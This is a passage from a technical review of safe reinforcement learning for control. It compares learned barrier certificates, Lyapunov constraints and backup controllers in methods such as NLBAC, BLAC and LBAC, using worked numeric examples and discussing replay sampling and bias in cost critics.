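Small critic errors can therefore hide distant violations. Making D more negative does not necessarily help, because the network's errors may grow with the magnitude of the values it predicts. If the error is 1 percent of |D|, it hides a single violation more than about 458 steps away, whatever the value of D. *NLBAC* uses values of D from −0.1 to −20, depending on the task.

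This matters more the earlier the system must react. The car with speed 1 needs only ten steps to stop, and a violation that close is easy to detect, but a ship that needs 500 steps to turn would get almost no warning. A distant violation and an unlikely one can also have the same effect on H. A violation ten steps ahead with a probability of 1 percent contributes −0.18, as does a certain violation 468 steps ahead.

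An ordinary value function contains the same information. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step before a violation, and a violation ends the run. With γ = 0.99, the value is 100 if the system stays safe forever and 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) if the violation comes after n steps. Subtracting 100 gives −100 × 0.99ⁿ, which equals H with D = −100.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, Acero et al., 2023) concerns the verification of safe policies. He et al. cite it as an example of building a certificate from transitions alone, but note that a controller still needs a model to use such a certificate, because the certificate takes only the state as input.

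*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Barrier Certificate* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also learns a barrier jointly with a policy. Zhao and colleagues group it with certificates that rely on labels of safe and unsafe states, which often come from human demonstrations and can be imprecise. H does not need a label for irrecoverable states, because the Bellman equation propagates the violation signal back to them.

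### How the safe set expands

H depends on the policy, so *NLBAC* updates the two in turn. Each new policy maximises the expected reward value of the next state, subject to

H(x') ≥ (1 − η)H(x) at every state,

where H is the certificate of the previous policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every state that was safe under the previous policy remains safe under the new one. If H(x) = 0, the constraint requires H(x') = 0, so the next state is also safe under the previous policy. The same argument then applies at every later step.

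A new state joins the safe set when one action can lead from it back into the set. Suppose the car's initial policy never changes its speed. Under this policy, the car is safe only if it is on the permitted side of the wall and is standing still or moving away. The next policy can also keep the car safe when it is moving toward the wall at 0.1, provided it has room to stop, because one step of braking brings it to rest. Each update raises the speed from which the car can stop by another 0.1, so after ten updates the safe set includes cars moving toward the wall at speed 1 with x ≤ 0.45.

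This theorem requires η to be at least 1, unlike the usual barrier condition. With η = 0.2 and H(x) = −10, the policy could satisfy the constraint by reaching a state with H = −8, even though a safe state was available. With η = 1, it must reach a state with H = 0. With η above 1, no action can satisfy the constraint at an unsafe state, because the required value of H is positive. The theorem then relies on a fallback rule that chooses the action with the highest H.

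The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the first policy is safe from at least some states, and that the optimiser always finds an acceptable policy where one exists. Under these conditions, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the safe set grows until it contains every state from which safety is possible, and that reward never decreases in states that are already safe.

The last assumption is demanding because it requires a search over all possible policies at every state. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent searches only near the current policy, so the safe set may stop growing early. The proof also uses the exact H, while a learned H may classify an unsafe state as safe and let the policy leave the true safe set.

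### A flat certificate with a sharp edge

H is zero throughout the safe set, so its value does not indicate when the system is approaching the edge. The table compares several quantities for the car at speed 1 under full braking, where the run ends at the first violation.

| Position x | Distance h | Smallest future h | H with D = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
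| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | −18.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.35 | −19.4 |

The distance h is positive in every row, so it does not indicate the danger at x = 0.5 and x = 0.8. The smallest future h, which He and colleagues' method estimates, falls gradually and measures how much room is left. H drops from 0 to about −18 just after x = 0.45. A neural network tends to smooth out jumps like this, so its errors are likely to be largest at the edge of the safe set, where the constraint matters most.

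In *NLBAC*'s practical algorithm, H also takes the action as an input. The network learns from the stored state, action, violation signal and next state, with the current policy's action at x' in the target:

b(x) + γH(x', π(x')).

This step needs no model and avoids the mismatch between old and current actions. However, the policy constraint does use a model, because *NLBAC* evaluates H at a next state predicted by a learned differential equation.

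An exact critic would make that prediction unnecessary. At a state that is not itself a violation, H(x, u) = γH(x', π(x')), so H at the next state is H(x, u)/γ. With η = 1, the constraint becomes H(x, π(x)) ≥ 0, which can be checked directly with the critic. An exact H also meets all three of He and colleagues' conditions for a state-action barrier function, with S as the set of states safe under π.

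This follows from the Bellman equation, but *NLBAC* does not test it. The predicted state may still help while the critic is inaccurate. A version without the model would need a small tolerance, since a network rarely returns exactly zero, and the tolerance would again hide distant violations. The experiments with the learned certificate ended training with few or no violations, but they do not test a fully model-free barrier constraint.

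### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Discounting gives later violations gradually less weight, while a fixed horizon ignores any violation beyond it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether a walking robot will avoid failure for the next K steps. They label a stored state unsafe if the same run fails within K steps of it, and they give sooner failures more weight in training.

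The horizon K must cover the time between the point of no return and the violation. For the car at x = 0.5 and speed 1, that time is eight steps. This state would be labeled safe with K = 5, even though the car is certain to cross the wall, and unsafe with K = 25.

Another term in the loss applies a barrier-like condition to consecutive stored states. The critic's value should not fall too quickly from a safe state to the next, but it should keep falling after an unsafe state. Ju and colleagues also train several critics and give more weight to the most pessimistic predictions.

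Failures become rare as the policy improves, so some methods keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate replay buffers and draw a fixed share of each minibatch from each. This prevents the critic from forgetting how the robot falls, but oversampling unsafe transitions inflates the predicted risk. If 1 percent of the states encountered are unsafe but half of each minibatch is, an unweighted classifier would assign a 50 percent risk to a state whose true risk is 1 percent. The output is therefore better understood as a conservative risk score than as a probability.

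The labels also depend on old policies. If an early policy coasted from x = 0.4 at speed 1, the car hit the wall and the buffer labels the state unsafe, even if the current policy would brake in time. Giving the critic the action as an input corrects only for the first action, because the old policy chose the later ones. *NLBAC* avoids this by using the current policy's action in its target. Ju and colleagues do not discuss this effect, but it should make their critic more cautious, especially with a long horizon.

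The critic then corrects the policy's actions in one of two ways. A critic of the state alone needs a prediction of the next state, which the experiments take from the simulator's own equations. A critic of the state and action needs no such prediction, and Ju and colleagues found that it generalised better to changed conditions. In both cases, they approximate the critic as a linear function of the action and calculate the smallest correction directly:

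correction = a × shortfall / (|a|² + σ²/λ).

Here a is the critic's gradient with respect to the action, the shortfall is the amount by which the proposed action violates the constraint, σ is the disagreement among the critics, and λ is a fixed weight.

For the point at x = 0.9 with a proposed push of 0.8, a is −0.1 and the shortfall is 0.06. If the critics agree, the correction is −0.6, which reduces the push to 0.2, the largest safe value. If σ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the correction is only −0.3, which reduces the push to 0.5 and violates the condition. The filter therefore corrects less when the critics disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. The pessimistic averaging counteracts this by increasing the shortfall, so the net effect depends on the settings.

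Ju and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot on flat and uneven ground, subjecting it to random action errors or sudden pushes. They trained the policy with PPO, which uses fresh data, so only the safety critic learned from replay buffers. Their method had the highest success rates under both kinds of disturbance. PPO with a neural barrier filter came second, and PPO without a filter failed quickly as action errors became more frequent.

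A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance between success and reward under the pushes. With 50 steps, the robot tended to do worse, particularly under frequent pushes on uneven ground. Ju and colleagues attribute this to harder-to-learn labels and an overly cautious critic. Outdated labels may also have contributed, since a 50-step label depends on twice as many old actions. The experiments do not separate these explanations, and all took place in simulation.

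## What happens when the safety and stability constraints conflict?

Suppose a robot moves in a plane by up to 0.1 along each axis per step, and its goal is at (0, 0). A wall covers x from 0.8 to 0.9 and y from −0.4 to 0.4. At (1, 0), the robot's distance to the wall is h = 0.1. With η = 0.2, the barrier condition lets it move at most 0.02 closer to the wall. If L is the distance to the goal and β = 0.1, the Lyapunov condition requires it to move the full 0.1 straight toward the goal, which would put it against the wall, so no action meets both conditions.

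The robot could still reach the goal by going around the wall, for example by moving up to (1, 1) and then along the diagonal. But moving up increases its distance from the goal from 1 to 1.41, so each of those steps violates the Lyapunov condition.

In the BLAC paper, Zhao and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of such a conflict. The robot may respect the barrier condition and get stuck near the obstacle, or it may pursue the goal and break the safety limit. Their car-following task can produce the second outcome. The NLBAC version of the task sets a minimum gap of 2.5 units, so the controlled car cannot safely keep its target distance of at least 9 units once the cars in front of and behind it are less than 11.5 units apart.

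Whether the conditions conflict also depends on L. Suppose L is the discounted future cost of a policy that already takes the detour in steps of 0.1, with γ_c = 0.99. Then L is 19.2 at (1, 0) and falls by 4.3 percent on the first step up, although the distance grows. With β = 0.04, the whole detour satisfies the Lyapunov condition, but with β = 0.1 it still does not. For a policy that stands still everywhere, L is 100 times the distance, so the conflict remains. BLAC learns L from past behaviour, so these conflicts are likely to be worst before the policy has found a way round.

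### Residuals that cannot both reach zero

If the robot at (1, 0) moves left by s, the barrier residual is s − 0.02. With L as the distance, the Lyapunov residual is 0.1 − s. For any s between 0.02 and 0.1, both constraints are violated and the residuals add up to 0.08, so the policy can reduce one violation only by increasing the other by the same amount.

BLAC raises each multiplier in proportion to its clipped residual, so both multipliers grow as long as training visits this state. If this were the only state and both learning rates were equal, the difference between the multipliers would stop changing only when the two residuals were equal, at s = 0.06. Equalizing the residuals again at the next position, (0.94, 0), would move the robot to x = 0.889, inside the wall.

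The combined loss doesn't give safety priority, so the scale of L also affects the balance. If L is 100 times the distance, the same updates push s almost to 0.1, and the robot reaches the wall in one step.

Two related methods give each state its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) shows that the multiplier goes to infinity at starting states where no policy can meet the safety constraint. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the reward then drops out of the objective at those states but not at the others. It suggests capping the multiplier to prevent divergence. BLAC uses one multiplier per constraint for all states, so a few states in front of a wall increase the penalty for violations everywhere.

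Control engineers often enforce the barrier condition strictly and allow violations of the Lyapunov condition. To do this, the controller solves a quadratic program (an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) at every step. This keeps the robot from colliding but not from getting trapped. It can move 0.02 toward the wall, then 0.016, and so on, until it has almost stopped at x = 0.9.

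*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that such resting points can be stable even for simple systems, so a robot pushed slightly away from one returns to it. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the resting points for control-affine systems and shows how to choose a parameter that removes the unwanted ones or confines them near the goal. Removing them may not be enough, because *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) describes robots that circle indefinitely near an obstacle, especially a concave one.

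### BLAC's backup controller

BLAC keeps the two constraints separate and hands control to a backup controller when they conflict. The backup controller starts from a default action u_nom and subtracts a correction m. At the current state, it solves

minimise ½mᵀQm + Σ k_i ε_i² − κ∇L(x)·g(x)m

subject to h_i(f(x) + g(x)(u_nom − m) + d(x)) ≥ (1 − η)h_i(x) − ε_i for every i.

The first term keeps the action close to the default. Each slack variable ε_i lets the program violate a barrier condition with a penalty, so it always has a solution. The last term favours actions that reduce L but does not require them.

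Suppose the robot is at (1, 0) and the default action is a full push left and up, (−1, 1). The barrier condition limits the leftward push to 0.2. If the penalty on slack is high, the program returns (−0.2, 1), and the robot slides up along the wall. The weight κ can't be too large. With Q as the identity matrix and L as the distance, a κ above about 25 cancels the upward push before the robot reaches the end of the wall, and the backup controller gets stuck too.

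This controller needs the model to predict h and to calculate how the action changes L. The replay buffer supplies only the data for the correction d and the Lyapunov network. The problem is a quadratic program only if the predicted h is linear in the action. For other barrier functions, Zhao and colleagues suggest a linear approximation or a solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

The rules for switching between the controllers depend on the task:

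| Task | Backup takes over when | Learned policy returns when | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | It is stuck near an obstacle | It has moved far from that spot, or a time limit has passed | The largest allowed |
| Five cars | The fourth car may be too close to the fifth | The fourth car has left the danger area | Zero |

These rules respond to signs of a conflict in each task but do not test whether any action could satisfy both conditions. Timing matters because, if the time limit expires when the robot has climbed only to y = 0.3, the closest point to the goal on that side of the wall is still the middle, so a learned policy that only reduces the distance would return to the trap.

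### NLBAC's learned backup policy

NLBAC replaces the quadratic program with a second neural network policy, which can handle barrier conditions of any shape. Zhao and colleagues call a state infeasible if no controller can approach the goal as the Lyapunov condition requires without immediately violating safety. In their earlier paper on the method, they give safety priority at such states and train a backup policy for them.

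The backup policy maximises the primary policy's value at the next state, subject only to the barrier conditions. It has its own multipliers and penalty coefficient, and trains on minibatches from the same buffer. NLBAC predicts the next states with its learned dynamics model. NLBAC's switching rules resemble BLAC's, except that the car task also has a time limit.

The objective assumes that the backup policy acts for one step before the primary policy resumes, but in practice the backup policy may stay in control for many steps. If the primary policy would return to the trap, its value function gives little guidance on how to escape. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely partly on randomness, by letting the designer set a higher entropy floor for the backup policy.

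A robot that chose its vertical push uniformly at random would need more than 50 steps on average to pass either end of the wall, while a constant full push would take five. How well a learned backup policy respects the barrier also depends on its training, whereas BLAC's program enforces the barrier condition directly on the predicted state, apart from any slack.

Like BLAC, NLBAC does not store the backup controller's transitions, so the buffer can lack the steps that led the robot out of a trap. SAC's critic can learn from actions that another controller chose, so storing these transitions might help the primary policy find the detour, though neither paper tests this.

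*Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller* (2022) argues that switching between controllers departs from on-policy learning and gives suboptimal results. This objection is weaker for methods with a replay buffer, which already learn from other policies' actions. It still applies if the final system keeps entering traps, because the backup controller may take a poor route.

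### Avoiding infeasible states

Zhao and colleagues argue that a backup policy can be unnecessary when NLBAC learns its barrier certificate. Their proof assumes that, at every infeasible state, each new policy has a positive probability of following the Lyapunov condition and causing a violation. The certificate H is then negative at those states, so the policy learns to avoid them through the barrier constraint. In the limit of infinitely many exact updates, a run that starts from a state that was safe under an earlier policy never enters an infeasible state.

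This removes the conflict by treating the area in front of the wall as unsafe, although the robot could stand there indefinitely without a collision. It does not help a robot that starts there. The argument also depends on the policy continuing to risk collisions at these states. If the policy learned to stop there, H would be zero and the constraint would no longer keep the robot out of the trap.

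### One function for both conditions

A control Lyapunov barrier function (CLBF) combines the stability and safety certificates in one function V. V must be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, below a threshold ĉ at every safe state, and at least ĉ at every unsafe state. Some controller must also reduce V by a fixed fraction at each step. If the dynamics are deterministic and V starts below ĉ, V keeps falling under that controller, so the system can't enter the unsafe region. Safety and progress toward the goal then both require V to decrease.

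Du and colleagues count a state as unsafe if the current policy cannot recover from it. Their algorithm, the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic (LBAC), learns V without a model by training a critic Q(x, u) on stored transitions and setting V(x) = Q(x, π(x)).

For the robot, a critic that includes the cost of a collision can assign high values to paths through the wall and lower values to the detour. Kushwaha and Biron's review describes a different combination, which they call a Lyapunov CBF. This method shifts a barrier function so that it is zero at the goal, then uses the shifted function to correct the controller's actions.

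LBAC changes some transitions before training on them:

| State x | Cost used | Next state used |
|---|---|---|
| In the goal region | 0 | x |
| Neither goal nor violation | Stored cost c | Stored next state x' |
| A violation | Large constant C | x |

The goal and violation states lead back to themselves. The critic's value is therefore 0 at the goal and C/(1 − γ) at a violation, where the cost C repeats forever. The designer labels the goal and violation states but, as with *NLBAC*'s certificate H, doesn't need to label irrecoverable states.

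### How large must the terminal cost be?

C has to be large enough that a distant violation costs more than a long but safe route. Du and colleagues assume that every run reaches either the goal or a violation within N steps. If c_max is the largest ordinary cost, a safe run costs at most

c_max(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

A run that reaches a violation after N steps costs at least Cγᴺ/(1 − γ), even if all earlier costs are zero. A threshold ĉ can separate the two if

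C > c_max(1 − γᴺ)/γᴺ.

The required C grows exponentially with N, because discounting shrinks the cost of a distant violation:

| γ | N | Smallest C as a multiple of c_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 250 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.7 |

A very large C makes the critic hard to train. With γ = 0.99, N = 1,000 and c_max = 1, safe states have values below 100, while violations have values of at least 2.3 million. A 0.01 percent error in the value of a violation is larger than the whole range of safe values. Raising γ reduces the required C, but makes the critic add up costs over a longer future.

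Du and colleagues use γ = 0.999, N = 200 and C = 2,000 in their experiment. The largest cost within the state limits is about 4.2, so the bound requires only C > 0.93. Safe runs cost at most about 760, and runs that end in a violation cost at least 1.6 million, so their threshold of ĉ = 2,000 easily separates the two.

If the algorithm counted the cost C only once at a violation, instead of repeatedly, a violation 200 steps ahead would add about 1,640 to V, which is less than the threshold.

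The assumption that every run ends at the goal or in a violation leaves out runs in which the robot gets stuck. With γ = 0.999, a robot that stays forever at a point with cost 1 has V = 1,000. This value is below ĉ, so the threshold classifies the point as safe even though the robot never reaches the goal.

### The theorem and the loss

A separate condition has to rule out getting stuck. Let A(x) be 1 if x is neither a goal state nor a violation, and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues require

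E[A(x')V(x')] − E[A(x)V(x)] < −α₄E[A(x)c],

where the averages cover the states that the policy visits over N steps. Their theorem also requires V to lie on the correct side of ĉ at every state, with upper and lower bounds related to the cost. It concludes that the system reaches the goal region safely within N steps if it starts at a safe state, and enters the unsafe region within N steps if it starts at an unsafe one.

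As in the proof for LAC, the average change in V over a long run approaches a limit of at least zero. If the system stayed forever in the area between the goal and the unsafe region, its cost would stay above a positive minimum and the right side of the inequality would be negative, which contradicts that limit. The system must therefore eventually leave that area.

A collision also counts as leaving. When x' is a violation, A(x') = 0, so the step enters the inequality as if V had fallen to zero. The safety conclusion therefore depends on whether the threshold correctly separates safe from unsafe states, and an averaged inequality cannot establish this for every trajectory.

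LBAC trains its critic by minimising the average of

½(Q(x, u) − y)² + λ[A(x')Q(x', π(x')) − A(x)Q(x, u) + α₄ĉ],

where y = c + γQ'(x', π(x')) is the usual target from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The first term fits the critic to the relabelled costs, and the second penalises it when V does not fall enough. LBAC raises the multiplier λ while the average decrease is too small. The policy then minimises Q(x, π(x)) with a minimum entropy requirement.

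Unlike LAC, which puts the decrease condition in the policy's loss, LBAC puts it in the critic's, so it can reduce the penalty by changing its estimates of V without improving the policy. If a robot stands still in front of the wall and the stored action is the one the current policy would take, the two Q terms are identical and cancel, so the extra term has no gradient for that transition, however large λ becomes. The robot can then escape only if ordinary critic and policy updates lead it to the detour.

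### LBAC's quadrotor experiment

Du and colleagues tested LBAC on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had to reach a target while avoiding two rectangular obstacles and the area near the floor. The actions were desired horizontal and vertical velocities, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps of 0.1 seconds.

LBAC was compared with three other model-free methods, RSPO, SQRL and RCPO, using five random seeds per method. LBAC, RSPO and SQRL converged within 2,300 episodes, but RCPO had not converged after 3,000. LBAC caused fewer violations during training than the other methods. It started with 500 episodes of ordinary SAC to explore the environment, and the paper does not state whether the other methods started the same way.

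Du and colleagues then plotted the boundary where V = 2,000, for a quadrotor with zero velocity, after 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 training episodes. The boundary gradually moved closer to the real obstacles, but the critic still marked some unsafe corners as safe, including one at the bottom right of the left obstacle. They attribute this to limited exploration. In the test runs, quadrotors that started in the safe region reached the goal, and the average V over ten runs tended to fall.

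They also transferred the trained policies from simulation to a Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, and measured its position with motion capture. They report better safety and goal-reaching than with the other methods in flights from heights of 0.35 and 1.2 metres. The paper shows trajectories but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the transfer was.

### Can separate constraints work?

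Du and colleagues chose a single function partly because separate ones failed in their task. A model-based quadratic program with a Lyapunov function and several barrier functions often left the quadrotor stuck at the wall in front of the target. They also tried reinforcement learning with two separate critics, which failed to converge, but they give no further details.

BLAC and NLBAC show that this failure does not always occur. BLAC used separate constraints successfully in both of its tasks, but its barrier functions were predefined and it had a backup controller, so its results do not show that two learned critics can work together without a backup.

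NLBAC's version with a learned certificate is a closer comparison because it trains separate Lyapunov and barrier critics and has no backup policy. The table gives averages over the last 50 training episodes. PVTOL is a simulated aircraft that takes off and lands vertically.

| Task | Predefined barrier and backup: reward | Safety cost | Learned barrier, no backup: reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
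| Unicycle | 692.6 | 0.00 | 663.7 | 0.51 |
| Five cars | 185.3 | 0.00 | – | – |
| PVTOL | 1,498.5 | 0.66 | 1,498.6 | 0.28 |
| Quadrotor | – | – | 259.3 | 0.09 |

NLBAC learned the quadrotor task with five seeds. Like LBAC's task, it involved a target and an obstacle in a vertical plane, so the result is evidence that separate critics can converge on a similar problem. But the layout differed, and NLBAC predicted next states with a learned model, while LBAC used only stored ones. Neither paper compares the two algorithms directly. Zhao and colleagues also do not test their methods without the backup controller in the tasks that use one, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

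Zhao and colleagues keep the barrier and Lyapunov functions separate so that designers can reuse them. If the robot's goal moves to the other side of the room, the distance to the wall is still a suitable barrier function, and only the Lyapunov function has to change. LBAC would have to learn all of V again. They also criticise LBAC for defining its barrier condition by an expected value, which still allows visits to some unsafe states.

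## How much data do these methods need, and does a learned model reduce it?

Training a constrained policy involves steps in the environment, constraint violations during those steps, and gradient updates. On a real robot, steps take time, violations can break the machine, and updates need only computing power. Claims of sample efficiency usually concern only the number of steps.

Replay saves environment steps because the learner reuses each one many times. With a buffer of one million transitions, minibatches of 256 and one update per step, it draws each transition 256 times on average before deleting it. PPO uses each batch for a few updates and then discards it. *Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports how many steps several algorithms need to reach the same return on four simulated robots, without safety constraints. On HalfCheetah,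 SAC needs 115,000 steps and PPO needs 950,000. The gap is smaller on Ant (300,000 against 980,000) and Hopper (845,000 against 1.64 million), and it almost disappears on Walker2d (905,000 against 980,000).

Methods trained for the same number of steps can differ widely in constraint violations. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained five methods on three simulated driving tasks: overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. Each method was trained for 512,000 steps per task, followed by 2,000 test runs. The table gives totals across the three tasks.

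| Method | Learns from | Collisions and off-road events in training | Test collisions | Test timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | Fresh data | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | Replay buffer | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | Replay buffer | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | Replay buffer | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | Replay buffer | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training but nearly twice as many test collisions as COX-Q, the method Li and colleagues propose. ORAC, which explores more boldly, had over twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. All five methods limit cumulative cost and use no barrier or Lyapunov condition.

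COX-Q controls violations by limiting exploration. It shifts the policy's average action in a direction expected to increase reward, and shortens the shift if the predicted cost would otherwise exceed the budget. For example, if the predicted cost is 0.2 below the budget and rises by 0.5 per unit of action, the shift can be at most 0.4. If the predicted cost already exceeds the budget, COX-Q looks for a direction that should raise reward without raising cost.

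A learner can also get by with fewer environment steps if it makes more updates per step. CAL was designed to do this, but Li and colleagues limited it to one update per step because more would have made it too cautious on tasks with rare costs. Updates also take time. In the *NLBAC* experiments, NLBAC took about two hours to run 200 episodes of the unicycle task, while CPO took 18 minutes.

### Certificates that change with the policy

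A dynamics model or a predefined barrier function stays valid when the policy changes, but a Lyapunov critic or a learned certificate such as NLBAC's H describes one policy and has to be updated as the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, each exact update of H multiplies its largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error to 1 percent of its starting value can take 459 updates at every state. The policy changes much more often than that, so the certificate lags behind the policy. NLBAC reduces this lag by giving its critics a higher learning rate than the policy.

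This relearning mainly requires more updates. A critic that takes the action as an input can relearn from old transitions, so the learner needs new environment steps only when the policy reaches states that the buffer does not cover.

The multipliers are harder to update from old data if they depend on how often the current policy violates a constraint. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this problem for SAC. If the algorithm updates everything after each step, it has only one fresh sample for the multiplier, but keeping the policy fixed while collecting a full batch loses much of SAC's sample efficiency.

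A common compromise is to use recent data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) updates its multiplier with only the newest states in the buffer. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses recent experience to predict how many steps remain before a violation and discards data from older policies. But recent data may contain few violations. If one step in 1,000 is a violation, 37 percent of 1,000-step windows contain none.

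BLAC and NLBAC avoid part of this problem because they compute their residuals with the current policy's actions. Old states are still useful to both methods, although the current policy may not visit them.

### Minibatches without violations

If 0.1 percent of stored transitions are violations, a minibatch of 256 has about a 77 percent chance (0.999²⁵⁶) of containing none. A minibatch with at least one has a violation rate of at least 0.39 percent, about four times the true rate. The average over many minibatches is still correct, but each update is noisy.

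A predefined barrier function is less affected by this because h gives the distance to danger at every state. NLBAC's H is trained on a signal that is zero except at violations, so most minibatches contain no direct evidence of danger, and the critic can only pass its existing estimates between states.

A critic can also underestimate costs when they are rare. Li and colleagues compared predicted and actual costs on navigation tasks with sparse obstacles. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the policies exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. COX-Q's cautious exploration made little difference because it relies on the same predictions. They conclude that, with sparse costs, this bias is a bigger problem than exploration.

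The policy update makes the bias worse by favouring actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions have the same true cost and the critic's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten predictions is typically about 1.5 below the true cost.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this bias by training two cost critics and using the higher prediction. In the example, this cuts the typical underestimate from 1.5 to about 0.65 if the two critics make independent errors. The method, CSAC-LB, extends SAC and needs neither a model nor pre-training.

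The "log barrier" in its name is a penalty on predicted cumulative cost, unrelated to a control barrier function. Its usual form is −(1/μ) log(margin), where the margin is the unused part of the cost budget. With μ = 10, the slope is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The logarithm is undefined once the policy exceeds the budget, so the smoothed version continues as a straight line and still pushes the policy back. BLAC's clipped penalty, by contrast, has zero slope until a violation occurs.

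The CSAC-LB paper reports high returns and better constraint satisfaction than its baselines, and describes the method as sample-efficient. This supports using replay with cumulative constraints, but provides little evidence of how much data a per-step barrier constraint needs.

Another remedy, proposed in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), is to keep a memory of unsafe states and raise the predicted cost of states near them. The method then corrects the bias that this extra cost introduces. The paper reports far fewer violations in training, with performance similar to the baselines. Li and colleagues note that the original implementation learns from fresh data, although the idea could also work with a replay buffer.

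### Showing the learner more violations

The learner can also sample violations more often, as Ju and colleagues do by storing safe and unsafe transitions separately, but oversampling inflates the predicted risk.

Weighting the loss can remove this inflation. If half of each minibatch is unsafe but the true share is 0.1 percent, weighting each unsafe sample by 0.002 and each safe one by 1.998 makes the average loss match uniform sampling, while every minibatch still contains 128 unsafe examples. Ju and colleagues do not include this correction in their loss. Their ablation varies the prediction horizon, not the sampling ratio, so it does not show how much the separate stores help.

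Oversampling violations changes a Bellman target only when the dynamics are random, because with deterministic dynamics a given state and action always lead to the same next state. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of causing a collision. If the learner samples each collision 100 times as often as each other transition, it estimates the chance at about 50 percent. *Replay For Safety* (2021) shows how the sampling scheme changes the values that Q-learning converges to, and deliberately biases the sampling to learn safe policies in two small grid worlds.

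Prioritised replay does not need labels for unsafe transitions. It draws each transition with probability proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the critic's latest error on that transition and α sets how strongly sampling favours large errors. If the error is 50 times larger at violations and α = 0.6, the learner draws violations about ten times as often. Their share of the samples rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, and the proportion of minibatches with no violations falls from 77 to 7 percent. Importance weights can correct the resulting bias by counting each sampled violation about a tenth as much.

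*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses this method because its risk costs are usually near zero, with occasional spikes. It sets the priority using a changing mix of the reward critic's error and the cost critic's error. With the reward error alone, the learner could overlook a dangerous transition whose reward was easy to predict.

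Prioritised replay without importance weights changes what the critic learns. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* that, in supervised learning, sampling in proportion to the error and minimising the squared error is equivalent to sampling uniformly and minimising the cubic error. With a squared error, the critic learns to predict the average outcome, but a cubic error gives more weight to large misses. If a violation has a probability of 0.1 percent, a critic trained with the cubic error predicts 3.1 percent. The bias reverses for likely violations, so the critic predicts 91 percent when the true risk is 99 percent.

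Pan and colleagues also point out that the stored priorities become outdated and that the sampling may cover the state space poorly. The algorithm updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition. Even with uniform sampling, a learner with one million transitions and minibatches of 256 draws each one about once every 3,900 updates. If a policy change makes an old transition dangerous again, its low priority can keep the algorithm from drawing it for even longer.

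Sampling priorities that help the critic can also harm the policy. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) argues that the policy should train on transitions where the critic's error is small, because a critic that is wrong at a state guides the policy poorly there. But the critic's error may be large at states near a violation. A predefined barrier function avoids this conflict for the safety constraint because its residual does not use a critic. With a learned certificate, the learner could draw separate minibatches for the critic and the policy.

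The sampling scheme also affects clipped and unclipped averages differently. BLAC's clipped average is zero only if every sampled state satisfies the condition. Sampling dangerous states more often therefore changes the strength of the penalty but not which policies satisfy the constraint everywhere. LAC averages residuals without clipping, so changing the sampling can turn a satisfied constraint into a violated one.

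Li and colleagues suggest that prioritised replay could improve cost estimates on their navigation tasks, but they did not test it. None of these papers tests a sampling scheme on BLAC or NLBAC.

### NLBAC's learned dynamics

A learned model can also save data by helping the policy use transitions already collected. NLBAC fits a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network predicts the state's rate of change and a numerical solver integrates this rate to predict the state at the end of a time step. Zhao and colleagues train the network on stored sequences of states and actions to reduce the average distance between predicted and recorded states.

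Since the network learns a rate of change, it can predict over different step lengths, whereas an ordinary network trained on steps of 0.02 seconds can predict only in steps of that length. This flexibility matters little in NLBAC's simulations, which use a fixed step in the tasks where the paper states one.

Unlike BLAC's Gaussian process, NLBAC's network can also learn the effect of the action if the stored actions vary enough. NLBAC still uses some prior knowledge in two of its four tasks, where it assumes that the system is control-affine and uses separate networks for the motion without any action and the effect of each unit of action.

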